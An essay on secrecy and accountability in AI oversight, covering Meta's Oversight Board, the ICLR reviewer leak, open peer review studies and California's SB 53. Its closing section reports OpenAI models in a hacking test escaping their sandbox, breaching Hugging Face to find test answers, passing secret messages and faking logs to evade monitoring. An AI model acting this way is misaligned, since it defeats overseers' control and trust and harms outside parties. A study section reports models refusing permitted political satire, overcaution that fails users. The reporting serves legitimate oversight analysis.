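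Adida similarly argued in 2008 that any protection against coercion requires a truly private exchange at some stage. A small panel can arrange this by meeting in person. Members could mark identical slips behind a screen, put them in a box and count them together. They would have no keys to lose, and they would have little way to prove how they voted if they left their phones outside. Outsiders would have to trust the people in the room, but a developer or regulator could send an observer to watch the box and the count.

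No ballot can prevent a developer from rewarding members based on the result. A developer could hint to all five members that it would reward them if its model passed, and it would need only the published outcome to decide whether to do so. A 5–0 total would even confirm that every member had voted as the developer wished. Restrictions on accepting jobs or payments from developers address this problem more directly than encryption does.

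### The cost to accountability

If a five-member body approves something 3–2 by secret ballot and the decision goes wrong, the two dissenters cannot prove they voted against it, and the three who approved it can claim they objected too. A legislature would therefore learn little by questioning individual members about their votes.

Letting members prove how they voted would protect the two honest dissenters, but it would also let a dishonest colleague sell a vote. If the two dissenters proved their votes, they would reveal how the other three voted.

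Secrecy also removes a way of detecting bias. With named votes, a journalist could compare a member's voting record with her consulting work and notice, for example, that she had approved every model from one client. This would not prove misconduct, since a member who honestly approves nine models in ten has a 12% chance of approving 20 in a row. But it would justify asking questions, particularly if she had often voted yes when most of her colleagues voted no. With anonymous totals, nobody could make the comparison, and a bought vote could decide a 3–2 approval undetected.

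A panel can recover some of this by acting before the vote. It can require members to declare their interests, exclude those with a direct stake, and publish the names of everyone who took part. It can also publish the arguments on both sides without saying who made them. These measures give outsiders something to question, but they do not help if a member conceals a bribe.

For such cases, a panel could let trustees open one member's vote when a court orders it. Helios technically allows this, because the keys that decrypt the total can also decrypt a single ballot. The original version deleted its key after producing the results and proofs. Deleting the key rules out a later investigation, but it also protects members from a future government or employer that wants to know how they voted. A panel that keeps its keys would need to tell members before they vote who could use them and on what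 grounds.

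## Meta's Oversight Board and its published rulings

Meta's Oversight Board keeps its members' votes secret without any encryption. The public knows who belongs to the board, but not which members decided a particular case. Each published ruling gives the reasons for the decision and the arguments of any members who disagreed, without naming them.

The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It began work in 2020 and had 20 members in July 2026. Under its June 2025 bylaws, Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies, which Meta can reject but must respond to publicly within 60 days.

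### How a panel reaches a ruling

A committee of board members chooses the cases. For a standard case, the board's staff then pick five available members at random, including at least one from the region the post mainly affects. In its charter, the Oversight Board (2023) allows panels to remain anonymous to protect members' safety and "independent judgment". The later bylaws keep panel members' names out of every ruling and give only safety and security as the reason.

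The panel meets in private and tries to reach a consensus. If it fails, the majority decides. All five members must take part, and none may abstain. Mattozzi and Nakaguma found that committees can decide better when uninformed members abstain, which this rule prevents. However, a panel can ask Meta and outside experts for more information before it votes.

The bylaws require a divided panel to include any dissenting views in its written decision. The draft then goes to the whole board, and any member can comment on it. A majority of the board can vote to send the case to a new panel but cannot rewrite the draft. Urgent cases, which the board must decide within 30 days, skip the full-board vote.

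Members must keep the discussions confidential and may issue only joint statements about a decision, so a dissenter whose argument is published cannot come forward to defend it.

Choosing panels from a larger board makes it harder to work out how a member voted. When five unnamed members come from a board of 20, even a unanimous ruling does not reveal any individual's vote. The rule that each panel include at least one member from the affected region weakens this protection somewhat. On average, a member has a one in four chance of sitting on a given panel, but if only two of the 20 came from the affected region, each would have at least an even chance.

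The secrecy mainly hides members' votes from outsiders. The bylaws do not require a secret ballot within the panel, so members may know how their colleagues voted. The bylaws also do not forbid Meta from finding out who is on a panel, and Meta maintains the software that delivers case files to members.

### The councillor's case

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a video, apparently made with AI, in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor and another user reported the video and then appealed, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. The other user took the case to the board.

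When the board announced the case in May 2026, it also published Meta's reasons for leaving the video up. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), Meta thought the video accused only some refugees of rape and so did not break its hateful conduct rules. Meta also gave the councillor less protection from manipulated images because she was a public figure. It saw no need to label the video as AI-generated, partly because few people had reacted to it and Meta considered it satirical.

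Outsiders could therefore challenge Meta's reasoning before the board ruled. The board does not always provide this much detail. In a case about a banned account, the digital rights group SMEX complained that the call for comments contained too few facts to judge whether Meta had followed its own rules.

The board ruled in September that Meta should have removed the video. According to the board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the majority thought the video accused refugees as a whole of serious crimes. A minority thought it targeted the councillor's supposed views, and that political speech deserved more protection.

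Members also disagreed about what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. The majority favoured a prominent "High Risk" AI label, one minority favoured a milder label, and another would have removed the video as misinformation.

| Date | Stage | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Users report the video and appeal to Meta | The video, but not the reports or appeals |
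| 21 May 2026 | The board announces the case | A description of the post, Meta's reasons and the board's questions |
| 4 June | Public comments close | The comments the board publishes, some possibly anonymous |
| June to September | The panel deliberates and the board reviews its draft | Nothing |
| 17 September | The board publishes its ruling | The outcome, majority and minority reasons, and recommendations |
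| By 24 September | Meta's deadline for removing the video | Whether the video is still online |
| By 16 November | Meta's deadline for answering the recommendations | Meta's answer to each recommendation |

The ruling does not give vote totals, but readers can partly work them out. If the opinions are those of the five-member panel alone, the vote on labels must have been 3–1–1, because a majority needs at least three votes and each of the two minorities needs at least one. The vote on hate speech could have been 4–1 or 3–2.

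The ruling gives members' reasons but no vote total, which is almost the opposite of an anonymous vote. The reasons are more useful than a total for judging this ruling, because readers can see that members disagreed over whom the video attacked and decide which side is more convincing. But without a total, readers cannot tell how close Meta came to winning.

After the ruling, Meta said it would take the video down, according to Infostart's Hungarian news report *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). The board also made nine recommendations, including warning screens and less prominence for high-risk AI content, according to PetaPixel's *Meta's Oversight Board Orders the Company to Remove Deepfake Videos From Facebook* (2026).

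The board aims to rule within 90 days of announcing a standard case, but this one took 119. The video stayed online throughout the process, for about ten months in total.

### What the 75% figure means

Yoshino and Lemos, two members of the board, wrote in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (July 2026) that it had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reported that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025.

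According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board requires proof from Meta that it has made a change and makes its own assessment. For example, after the board recommended telling users why Meta had removed their posts, including when a government had asked for the removal, Meta published evidence that users were receiving the notifications.

However, the annual report's 74% figure covers "implementation or progress", so some of the recommendations it includes may be far from complete. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* made a much stronger claim, that Meta had "ultimately implemented" 75% of the recommendations.

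The share also depends on how one counts repeated advice. The board has made similar recommendations about government requests in three cases, and Meta tracks its progress on all three together. If Meta made the change, that could count as one success or three.

A single percentage also counts trivial and major changes equally. Meta agreed in 2024 to label AI-generated content, as the board had recommended. But Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reported that Meta had not agreed to many of the board's earlier recommendations about AI labels. Readers need the list of individual recommendations to judge how well Meta handles deepfakes.

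### The case for and against unnamed panels

The board rules on posts about wars, elections and religious hatred, so angry users or governments might threaten members they could identify. Something similar happened at an AI conference, where reviewers were harassed after their names leaked. Keeping the panel's names secret also makes lobbying harder, because a lobbyist who does not know which five members have a case would have to approach all 20.

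The trustees also cannot remove members because of their rulings, and members' pay does not depend on the outcome. Those rules might be enough to protect members' independence even if their names were public, but they would not protect members' physical safety.

Anonymity also makes the board answer for its rulings as an institution, so fifteen members share responsibility for a decision they did not vote on. They all receive the draft and can ask for a new panel, which makes this fairer, but they do not get that chance in urgent cases.

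The main drawback is that outsiders learn even less about a member's record than they would from an ordinary secret ballot, because they do not know who took part. A journalist who discovered that a member had a financial tie to Meta could not find out whether that member had sat on a relevant case.

The board handles such conflicts internally. Members must tell its director if shares in Meta make up a significant part of their wealth, and must withdraw from a case if they have a serious conflict of interest. The board generally does not name members who withdraw. When the director decides that a conflict is too minor to require withdrawal, staff make a note of it, but the bylaws do not require them to publish the note, so the public has to trust the director's judgement.

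### Meta's money and Meta's limits

Meta funds the board through a trust and appoints the trustees, who formally appoint the board's members. Meta cannot take back money it has given to the trust, even if it dislikes a ruling, but it can refuse to give more.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly and told members that funding might stop after 2028. Meta had also been sending the board fewer cases. In May the company committed another $13 million to keep the board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

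The board had sharply criticised Meta in April 2025 for ending its US fact-checking programme, but that does not show that the cuts were a punishment. Platformer's sources pointed to budget pressure and changing priorities. The board has also continued to criticise Meta, including in an October 2026 statement by its co-chairs about Meta's treatment of the "No Kings" Instagram account and its handling of elections (Oversight Board, 2026). Still, members who know that their budget is under negotiation may hesitate to anger the company, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

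In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, one of the board's founding members acknowledged the weakness but maintained that Meta's funding had not compromised the board's independence. The article proposed a fund that the whole industry would pay into, so that no single company could end the work.

Meta also sets much of the board's scope. The board cannot review private messages, WhatsApp or Marketplace posts, and Meta can refuse requests for information that Meta considers unnecessary for a decision. Meta can amend the part of the bylaws that contains these limits with the trustees' consent, and it needs two-thirds of the board to agree only if the change takes away a power it has already granted. The board's existing powers are therefore fairly secure, but it cannot extend them without Meta.

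This has affected the board's plans for AI. By April 2026, Meta had declined to go ahead with the board's plan to work with other companies, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. Quartz (2026) reported that this would require changes to the board's legal documents.

### The proposal for AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos argued that AI companies should set up independent bodies to rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. The overseers would come from many parts of the world and have binding powers, secure funding and control over their own membership. They would apply standards that the company could not change when they became inconvenient. The public would see the body's decisions, how it made them and how the company responded. By this measure, Yoshino and Lemos found Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust far too secretive.

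The argument comes from members of the Oversight Board, who have an interest in it because the board is looking for work beyond Meta. They disclosed their membership and called the board "far from perfect".

Yoshino and Lemos's own board only partly meets these conditions. It chooses its own candidates but depends on Meta for money. It uses international human rights law as an outside standard, but its charter also requires it to apply Meta's content policies, which the company can rewrite. It publishes its decisions and reasons, but not who took part or how many voted each way. Yoshino and Lemos did not include names or vote totals among the minimum features of an AI oversight body.

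### The board's study of ten AI models

To show what it could contribute, the board also published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which tested whether AI models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. In March 2026, researchers put seven requests to ten models from six companies. The requests concerned four leaders or institutions in each of ten places, five with actively enforced laws against political criticism and five without. The researchers made each request five times, which would have produced 14,000 responses, but technical failures reduced the total to 13,524.

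A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, labeled each response as a refusal or not. Its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a separate sample.

When the researchers asked for a protest flyer or a satirical poem, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The models differed greatly:

| Refusals to write a critical flyer or poem | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
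|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

The study cannot show that restrictive laws caused the refusals. Taiwan has strong protection for free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate, so something else must also affect refusals. When the researchers asked for opinions instead, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. The researchers tested only in English and used the underlying models rather than the chatbots most people use.

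The published figures are detailed enough to reveal an apparent mistake. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write a flyer or poem, but a table lists a 25% refusal rate for it in Taiwan. The figures beside its name average about 7% across the five permissive places, which matches the text's figure for DeepSeek-V3, so several rows in the table probably have the wrong model names. The error does not change the overall 14%, but anyone comparing companies could blame the wrong one.

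The study names the board member and two staff members who led it, which shows that the board can be open about who did its work when no vote is involved. It also shows that a body can test models already on sale without a company's permission, though it could not test unreleased models this way. The companies do not have to respond, and Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that the board had no formal way to influence them.

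### Using the model for release decisions

An AI safety panel could easily adopt the practice of publishing dissenters' reasons without their names. If two of its five members thought that a developer had tested a model too briefly, the panel could publish their argument alongside the majority's reply. Outsiders would then know what to look for after the release. The panel could also require the developer to answer its recommendations publicly before the launch, rather than within 60 days.

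The board's usual timetable would be too slow for decisions about releasing AI models. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks after withholding Astra, less than half the time the board spent on the councillor's case. The board's 30-day limit for urgent cases is more realistic, and matches the longest period of early access that the US government has requested from developers. But a panel that skipped full-board review to save time would lose a check on its mistakes.

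A developer would also have to wait for a safety panel's ruling before releasing a model. Meta could leave the councillor's video online while the board deliberated and then remove it, but a developer cannot undo the harm from a dangerous model so easily. Once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, it cannot recall the copies.

Secret evidence is a harder problem. Readers of the councillor's ruling know what the video said and can judge the decision for themselves, but those reading a ruling on an unreleased model might see only a summary of the tests. If the developer could also withhold evidence from the panel, as Meta sometimes can from the board, the panel might approve a model without knowing about its worst results. It would need the power to refuse approval until it had seen them.

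Under the board's rules, Meta has about three days to check some rulings for private information before the board releases them, but it cannot change anything else of substance. An AI developer could similarly flag details that might help an attacker before a safety ruling is published. Somebody independent should decide what to remove, because a developer could call almost any embarrassing result dangerous.

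Anonymous panels would be difficult to arrange because they need a large pool of members. AI companies would have to find perhaps 20 people with the right technical knowledge and no disqualifying ties, and several companies might need to share one pool. If the whole pool reviewed each draft, 20 people instead of five would need access to the secret evidence, which would increase the risk of a leak.

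Developers may also resist giving such a body binding power. The board's binding rulings each concern particular posts, so Meta loses little by obeying them. A developer could lose far more by obeying a ruling against a new model.

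## The leak of reviewers' names at an AI conference

Meta's Oversight Board keeps the names of its panel members secret, partly for their safety. Reviewers for a large AI conference lost their anonymity in November 2025, when a software flaw let outsiders copy a list of who had reviewed which paper. Some soon received threats and bribe offers.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a yearly machine learning conference. Its reviewers judge research, not product safety, and have no say over which models a company releases. If they make a mistake, the conference accepts a weak paper or delays a good one. But like members of a safety panel, they criticise the work of people who may later be able to help or harm them.

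### How ICLR reviews papers

Each reviewer lists the strengths and weaknesses of a paper and recommends accepting or rejecting it. The authors can reply, and the reviewers can then change their scores. An area chair, who oversees the reviewers for a group of papers, weighs the reviews and the discussion and writes a recommendation. More senior organisers help with the hardest cases. For the 2026 conference, authors received their reviews on 11 November 2025 and had until 3 December to discuss them, according to ICLR's guide for reviewers.

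In a retrospective published the following March, ICLR (2026) reported that 18,054 reviewers had written 76,139 reviews, about four each. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of valid submissions.

ICLR publishes every submitted paper and its reviews during the review process, even if it later rejects the paper, and anyone may comment on them. It withholds the reviewers' names from the authors and the public. The organisers know who wrote each review and may reject a reviewer's own papers as a penalty for careless reviewing.

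Less than three months before the leak, Rao, Payan and colleagues surveyed 2,385 researchers for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025). About half said they had more incentive to write a good review if the conference might publish it. But a third of reviewers already feared that someone would work out who they were.

### The leak

ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a non-profit platform that serves more than 2,000 conferences and workshops. On the morning of 27 November, the organisers learned of a flaw in the platform's API (the interface other programs use to request data) that revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed the flaw about an hour later.

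An hour after the fix, the organisers learned that a file with the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers was already circulating online. In an account published on 3 December, ICLR said this was 45% of the conference. That percentage must be of a larger total than the 19,525 valid submissions ICLR later reported.

Early the next morning, the organisers found that someone had named the reviewers in public comments on 600 papers. They deleted the comments and stopped all public commenting. By 1 December they had got every public copy of the file they knew of taken down, but they could not remove copies that people had already saved.

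The organisers heard of possible attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. They also found that people who were neither authors nor reviewers had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. They did not publish the number of cases, so we do not know how common this was.

The organisers also received reports that people may have known about the flaw and used it as early as 11 November, the day the discussion began. Someone could have pressured reviewers for 16 days before the organisers knew of the flaw. Reviewers often raise or lower their scores during the discussion for good reasons, and the organisers had no reliable way to tell these changes from ones made under pressure.

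### Three repairs and their costs

Starting again with new reviewers and area chairs would have been the simplest fix, but the organisers decided against it because it would have created an unreasonable amount of work and disrupted other conferences. They took three steps instead.

First, they froze the discussion six days before it was due to end, so that nobody could gain by pressing a reviewer to change a score. The freeze interrupted authors who were still answering criticisms and reviewers who were still considering the answers.

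Next, the organisers restored all reviews and scores to their state on 11 November. This removed any changes that reviewers had made under pressure, but also the honest ones. If a reviewer had raised a score because of a convincing new experiment, the old score returned. If the earlier versions had no longer existed, the organisers would have had to trust all the current scores or throw out the reviews.

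Finally, the organisers gave every paper a new area chair, so that people with the leaked file would no longer know whom to influence. The new chairs had to read the original reviews and the unfinished discussion and estimate what the outcome would have been if the discussion had continued. The organisers put chairs into groups of three to consult on difficult cases, let them ask for a lighter workload, and gave them until 6 January to finish. Even so, the chairs had more work and less help from the reviewers, who could no longer say whether the authors had persuaded them.

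None of these steps made the reviewers anonymous again. Anyone who had kept the file could still match names to reviews, and an author with a grudge could wait years before acting on it.

The organisers also banned the person who had spread the names, and rejected the papers of ICLR members who had harassed reviewers or tried to collude with them. But many of the reported cases involved people from outside the ICLR community, who had no papers for the organisers to reject.

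### What the organisers measured

In their retrospective, the organisers wrote that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to earlier years, and they took this as a sign that the repairs had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but they did not publish the comparison, and it is weak evidence about how individual papers were treated. If the new chairs had wrongly rejected 300 papers and wrongly accepted 300 others with similar scores, the overall pattern would have looked the same.

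The comparison also cannot show how much the threats and bribes affected reviewers, because the organisers had discarded the scores that might have revealed this. It does not show whether reviewers became less candid afterwards, either. The organisers wrote that the threats had left reviewers feeling pressured to change their scores, but they based this on reports they had received, not on a measurement.

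According to *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026), the leak also exposed reviewers at several other conferences, and some researchers responded by calling for fully open reviewing.

The damage depended partly on when the leak happened. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) described a much smaller problem at a reviewing service for language-processing research. Reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews before the leak, so there was little left to influence. The service replaced the chairs of nine papers as a precaution, although it had no evidence that the papers' authors had looked up the names. It also promised new reviewers for any resubmitted paper whose earlier reviewers had been exposed.

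Organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, worried about trust. As they began recruiting reviewers for the following year, they promised in *To Our Reviewers* (2025) not to tolerate harassment or misuse of information. The number of people who refused to review because of the leak is unknown.

### Ninety-four fake reviewers

Anonymity can also protect dishonest reviewers. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities, which OpenReview's staff found in investigations in 2024 and 2025. All four authors work for OpenReview or sit on its board.

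In this fraud, a researcher signed up as a reviewer under the name of a real, qualified colleague, giving the colleague's job and publications but an email address that the researcher controlled. The researcher then tried to get the false reviewer assigned to the researcher's own paper, either by expressing interest in it or by adjusting the false profile to look like a good match. If this worked, the researcher could recommend the paper for acceptance. Some people created several false reviewers to improve their chances.

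Checking email addresses did not stop this. Each of the 94 profiles had an email address that its creator had confirmed by clicking a link, and 92 of the addresses were at well-regarded universities. Many universities let members and visitors create extra addresses, so a visitor could create one resembling a professor's name.

*University email addresses no longer effective bulwark against fake peer review* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the investigators found the 94 among thousands of profiles. They may have missed some cases, so we can't tell from this how common the fraud is.

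Shah and colleagues recommended checking that reviewers wrote the publications they list, for example by requiring them to log in with the account they used to submit those papers. They also suggested asking established researchers to vouch for newcomers, looking closely at profiles created just before a deadline, and making it harder to manipulate which papers a reviewer receives.

### Two kinds of anonymity

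The leak and the fake profiles involved different kinds of anonymity. Reviewers can be anonymous to the public but known to the organisers, or anonymous even to the organisers.

ICLR promised to keep reviewers anonymous only to the public, which let the organisers check reviewers' qualifications, look for conflicts of interest and punish bad work. This arrangement also required a record linking names to reviews, and that record leaked.

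The impostors had hidden their identities from the organisers, who had the wrong name for each of them. If a conference let everyone hide their identity from the organisers, it would have no list of real names to leak, but it could not stop authors from reviewing their own papers.

By using a verifiable secret ballot, a body can also know who its members are without knowing how each of them voted. Written opinions are harder to keep anonymous from the organisers, who need to ask the writers questions and judge whether their work is careful. A safety panel could therefore verify its members' identities and financial interests, keep their votes secret even from its own staff, and restrict access to the record of who wrote which assessment.

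### What happens when reviewers give their names

If secrecy is hard to guarantee, a body might consider naming its reviewers from the start. Medical journals have tested this. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reported a randomised trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal. The journal sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and asked one, chosen at random, to reveal their name to the authors, while the other stayed anonymous.

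Of the reviewers first invited, 35% declined when they would have to be named, compared with 23% when they would not. The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 24 percentage points. To fill five seats at these rates, a safety panel would have to approach about eight people instead of six or seven. Who refused might matter more than how many, particularly if only a few people had the necessary expertise.

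Among the reviewers who took part, naming made almost no difference to the quality of reviews. Editors rated the reviews without knowing which reviewers had agreed to be named. Those reviewers' reviews averaged 3.09 out of 5, and the anonymous ones averaged 3.06. The two groups also took about the same time.

The evidence on candour is weaker. Named reviewers recommended publishing 56% of the papers and anonymous reviewers 51%, counting only papers on which both made a clear recommendation. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out that naming makes reviewers considerably more lenient. The editors rated each review's content and tone but not its accuracy, so a polite review that missed a serious error could still score well. The trial also could not show what the people who declined would have written.

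In a second BMJ trial, reported in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (2010), van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans told some reviewers that their signed reports might appear online beside the paper. The other reviewers knew that only the authors would see them. Quality again hardly differed, but reviewers who expected possible publication spent an average of 182 minutes on a review, compared with 157 for the others.

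Fifty-five percent of the people approached for this second trial declined. They declined before learning which group they would be in, so the trial cannot show how many were put off by the prospect of publication. Many said they were too busy.

A journal can also publish reviews without the reviewers' names. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) studied 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017 at five journals that began publishing reviews and let reviewers choose whether to add their names.

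The share of people who accepted an invitation to review fell from 43.6% before the change to 30.9% afterwards. But it may have started falling earlier, and it also fell at five similar journals that had not changed their policy. After accounting for these trends, Bravo and colleagues found no significant effect of publication on reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations or their speed.

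Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to be named. Those who did made more favourable recommendations, probably because people are happier to sign praise than criticism. If a safety panel let members choose whether to sign their opinions, they might likewise sign approvals and leave objections anonymous. Readers might then guess that an unsigned opinion came from someone afraid of the developer.

Reviewers are sometimes more willing to sign their reports. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* describes an earlier study at the British Journal of Psychiatry, in which 76% of reviewers agreed to sign and the signed reports scored about 5% higher for quality. How many agree may depend on the field and on who will read the report.

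These studies suggest that publishing reviewers' reasons without their names does little harm, but that publishing their names makes it harder to recruit reviewers. However, none of these reviewers were ruling on a product worth billions of dollars, and members of a safety panel might face much greater pressure.

### What a safety panel should assume

A panel that promises anonymity should plan for a possible leak of its records. Technical expertise does not prevent leaks. In January 2026, an attacker used a flaw in a different reviewing platform to download about 500 papers submitted to a computer security conference, according to HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026). The attacker could not obtain reviewers' names.

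METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also reported security incidents, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR keeps its most sensitive information behind stricter barriers, and it believed the attackers had not reached any of it. A panel could similarly store the list linking members to their opinions separately from its ordinary files.

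The panel could also delete each list after a fixed time. If the chance of a leak is 3% each year, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is about 26%. A leak in the tenth year would expose a decade of opinions if the panel kept every list, but only the latest ones if it deleted each list after a year. Deleting the lists would leave less evidence for a later investigation, as deleting the key to a secret ballot would.

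Members can also be identified from what they write, without a leak. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) tested this on 298 signed reviews from one platform. They removed the names and used software to compare each review with papers from the same broad field, typically about 414, and with the replies those papers' authors had published to their own reviewers. The aim was to find a paper the reviewer had written, which would narrow the search to its authors.

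The software ranked the right paper first for 34.6% of the reviews and in the top ten for 63.4%. Random guessing would have put it in the top ten 5.3% of the time. When GPT-6 Astra did the final ranking, the right paper came first 56.4% of the time, at a cost of about 48 cents per review.

Disguising the writing style helped only a little. After an AI model had thoroughly paraphrased the reviews, the original version of the software still put the right paper in its top ten 49.7% of the time, because the technical points in a review also reveal what its writer knows about. Wang and Luo acknowledged that the results might be worse at a conference with thousands of papers. But a safety panel might have only five members, most of whom have published research, so an outsider would have far fewer candidates. If the panel publishes anonymous dissents, it should assume that some readers will correctly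 guess who wrote them.

A panel can therefore tell members that it will not publish their names, who will have access to the names and when it will delete them, but it cannot honestly promise that nobody will ever find out who they are. Some candidates may decline after hearing this, but those who accept will know the risk before they write anything, unlike the Federal Reserve officials who learned about their transcripts years later.

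The panel should also decide in advance what it will do if names leak before a ruling. If members wrote dated assessments before meeting, the panel could check which opinions changed after the leak. It will need replacements for exposed members. ICLR could move papers between area chairs because it had many, but a five-member panel with no reserves would have to let exposed members finish the case or delay its decision. A delay could help a developer that was free to release the model in the meantime.

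## California's anonymised reports on AI safety incidents

A body that cannot be sure of keeping names secret can publish totals instead, as California will do with AI safety incidents. SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, requires companies that train the most powerful models to report certain incidents to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

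In summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and the office said the law did not require a report. The first annual summary could therefore leave out one of the year's best-known incidents.

### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

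- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

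A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

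A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It need not give the date of discovery, so the office could not tell from the required details alone whether the developer had met the 15-day deadline.

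Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million risks a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. SB 53 sets no such penalty for smaller developers, although they have the same duty to report.

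### From the agency to the public

The public cannot obtain the individual reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law. The office may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to security and trade secrets.

The annual summary must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed since its previous summary. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law prohibits it from revealing. It does not have to disclose that it has left something out, although SB 53 generally requires developers to describe and justify any redactions in the safety documents they publish.

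The law requires the office to send its summary to the Legislature and the governor, but does not explicitly require the office to publish it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have required the Attorney General to publish a single summary of incident and whistleblower reports. The final law does not exempt the summary itself from public-records requests, so outsiders should be able to get a copy.

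The information may be old by the time it is published. If the office reviews an incident in January 2027, just after finishing its first summary, the incident will not appear in a summary until January 2028. Some incidents may never appear, because the office can let developers instead follow a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict, and that rule would not have to require reports to California.

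Nobody can yet judge how the office will use its discretion. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the State of California's online record of the summaries the office must send the Legislature, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. As of August 2026, it listed no filings.

### The whistleblower summary

The Attorney General must produce a separate annual summary of whistleblower reports, also from 1 January 2027. The duty comes from section 22757.14(d) of the Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added. The grounds for omitting information are similar, but also include protecting the employee's confidentiality.

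The Attorney General's summary covers reviewed reports from "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Because they do not have to wait for an incident, the summary could include warnings about problems that never become reportable to the Office of Emergency Services.

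The summary will still miss many concerns. Covered employees may report to a manager or a federal authority instead, and the Attorney General might not hear of it. Other employees have legal protection when they report violations of the law, but the summary does not have to count their reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that contractors do not have this protection, although AI companies often hire them to test models. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue.

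### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI then disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, on a network with no direct internet access. The models exploited an unknown flaw in a service that downloaded software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

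At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the local news site Mission Local. Three of the four categories clearly did not apply, since there were no known deaths or injuries and no known losses near $1 billion.

The fourth category, deception, is harder to dismiss. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the AI agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to evade monitoring. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing the models' ability to hack.

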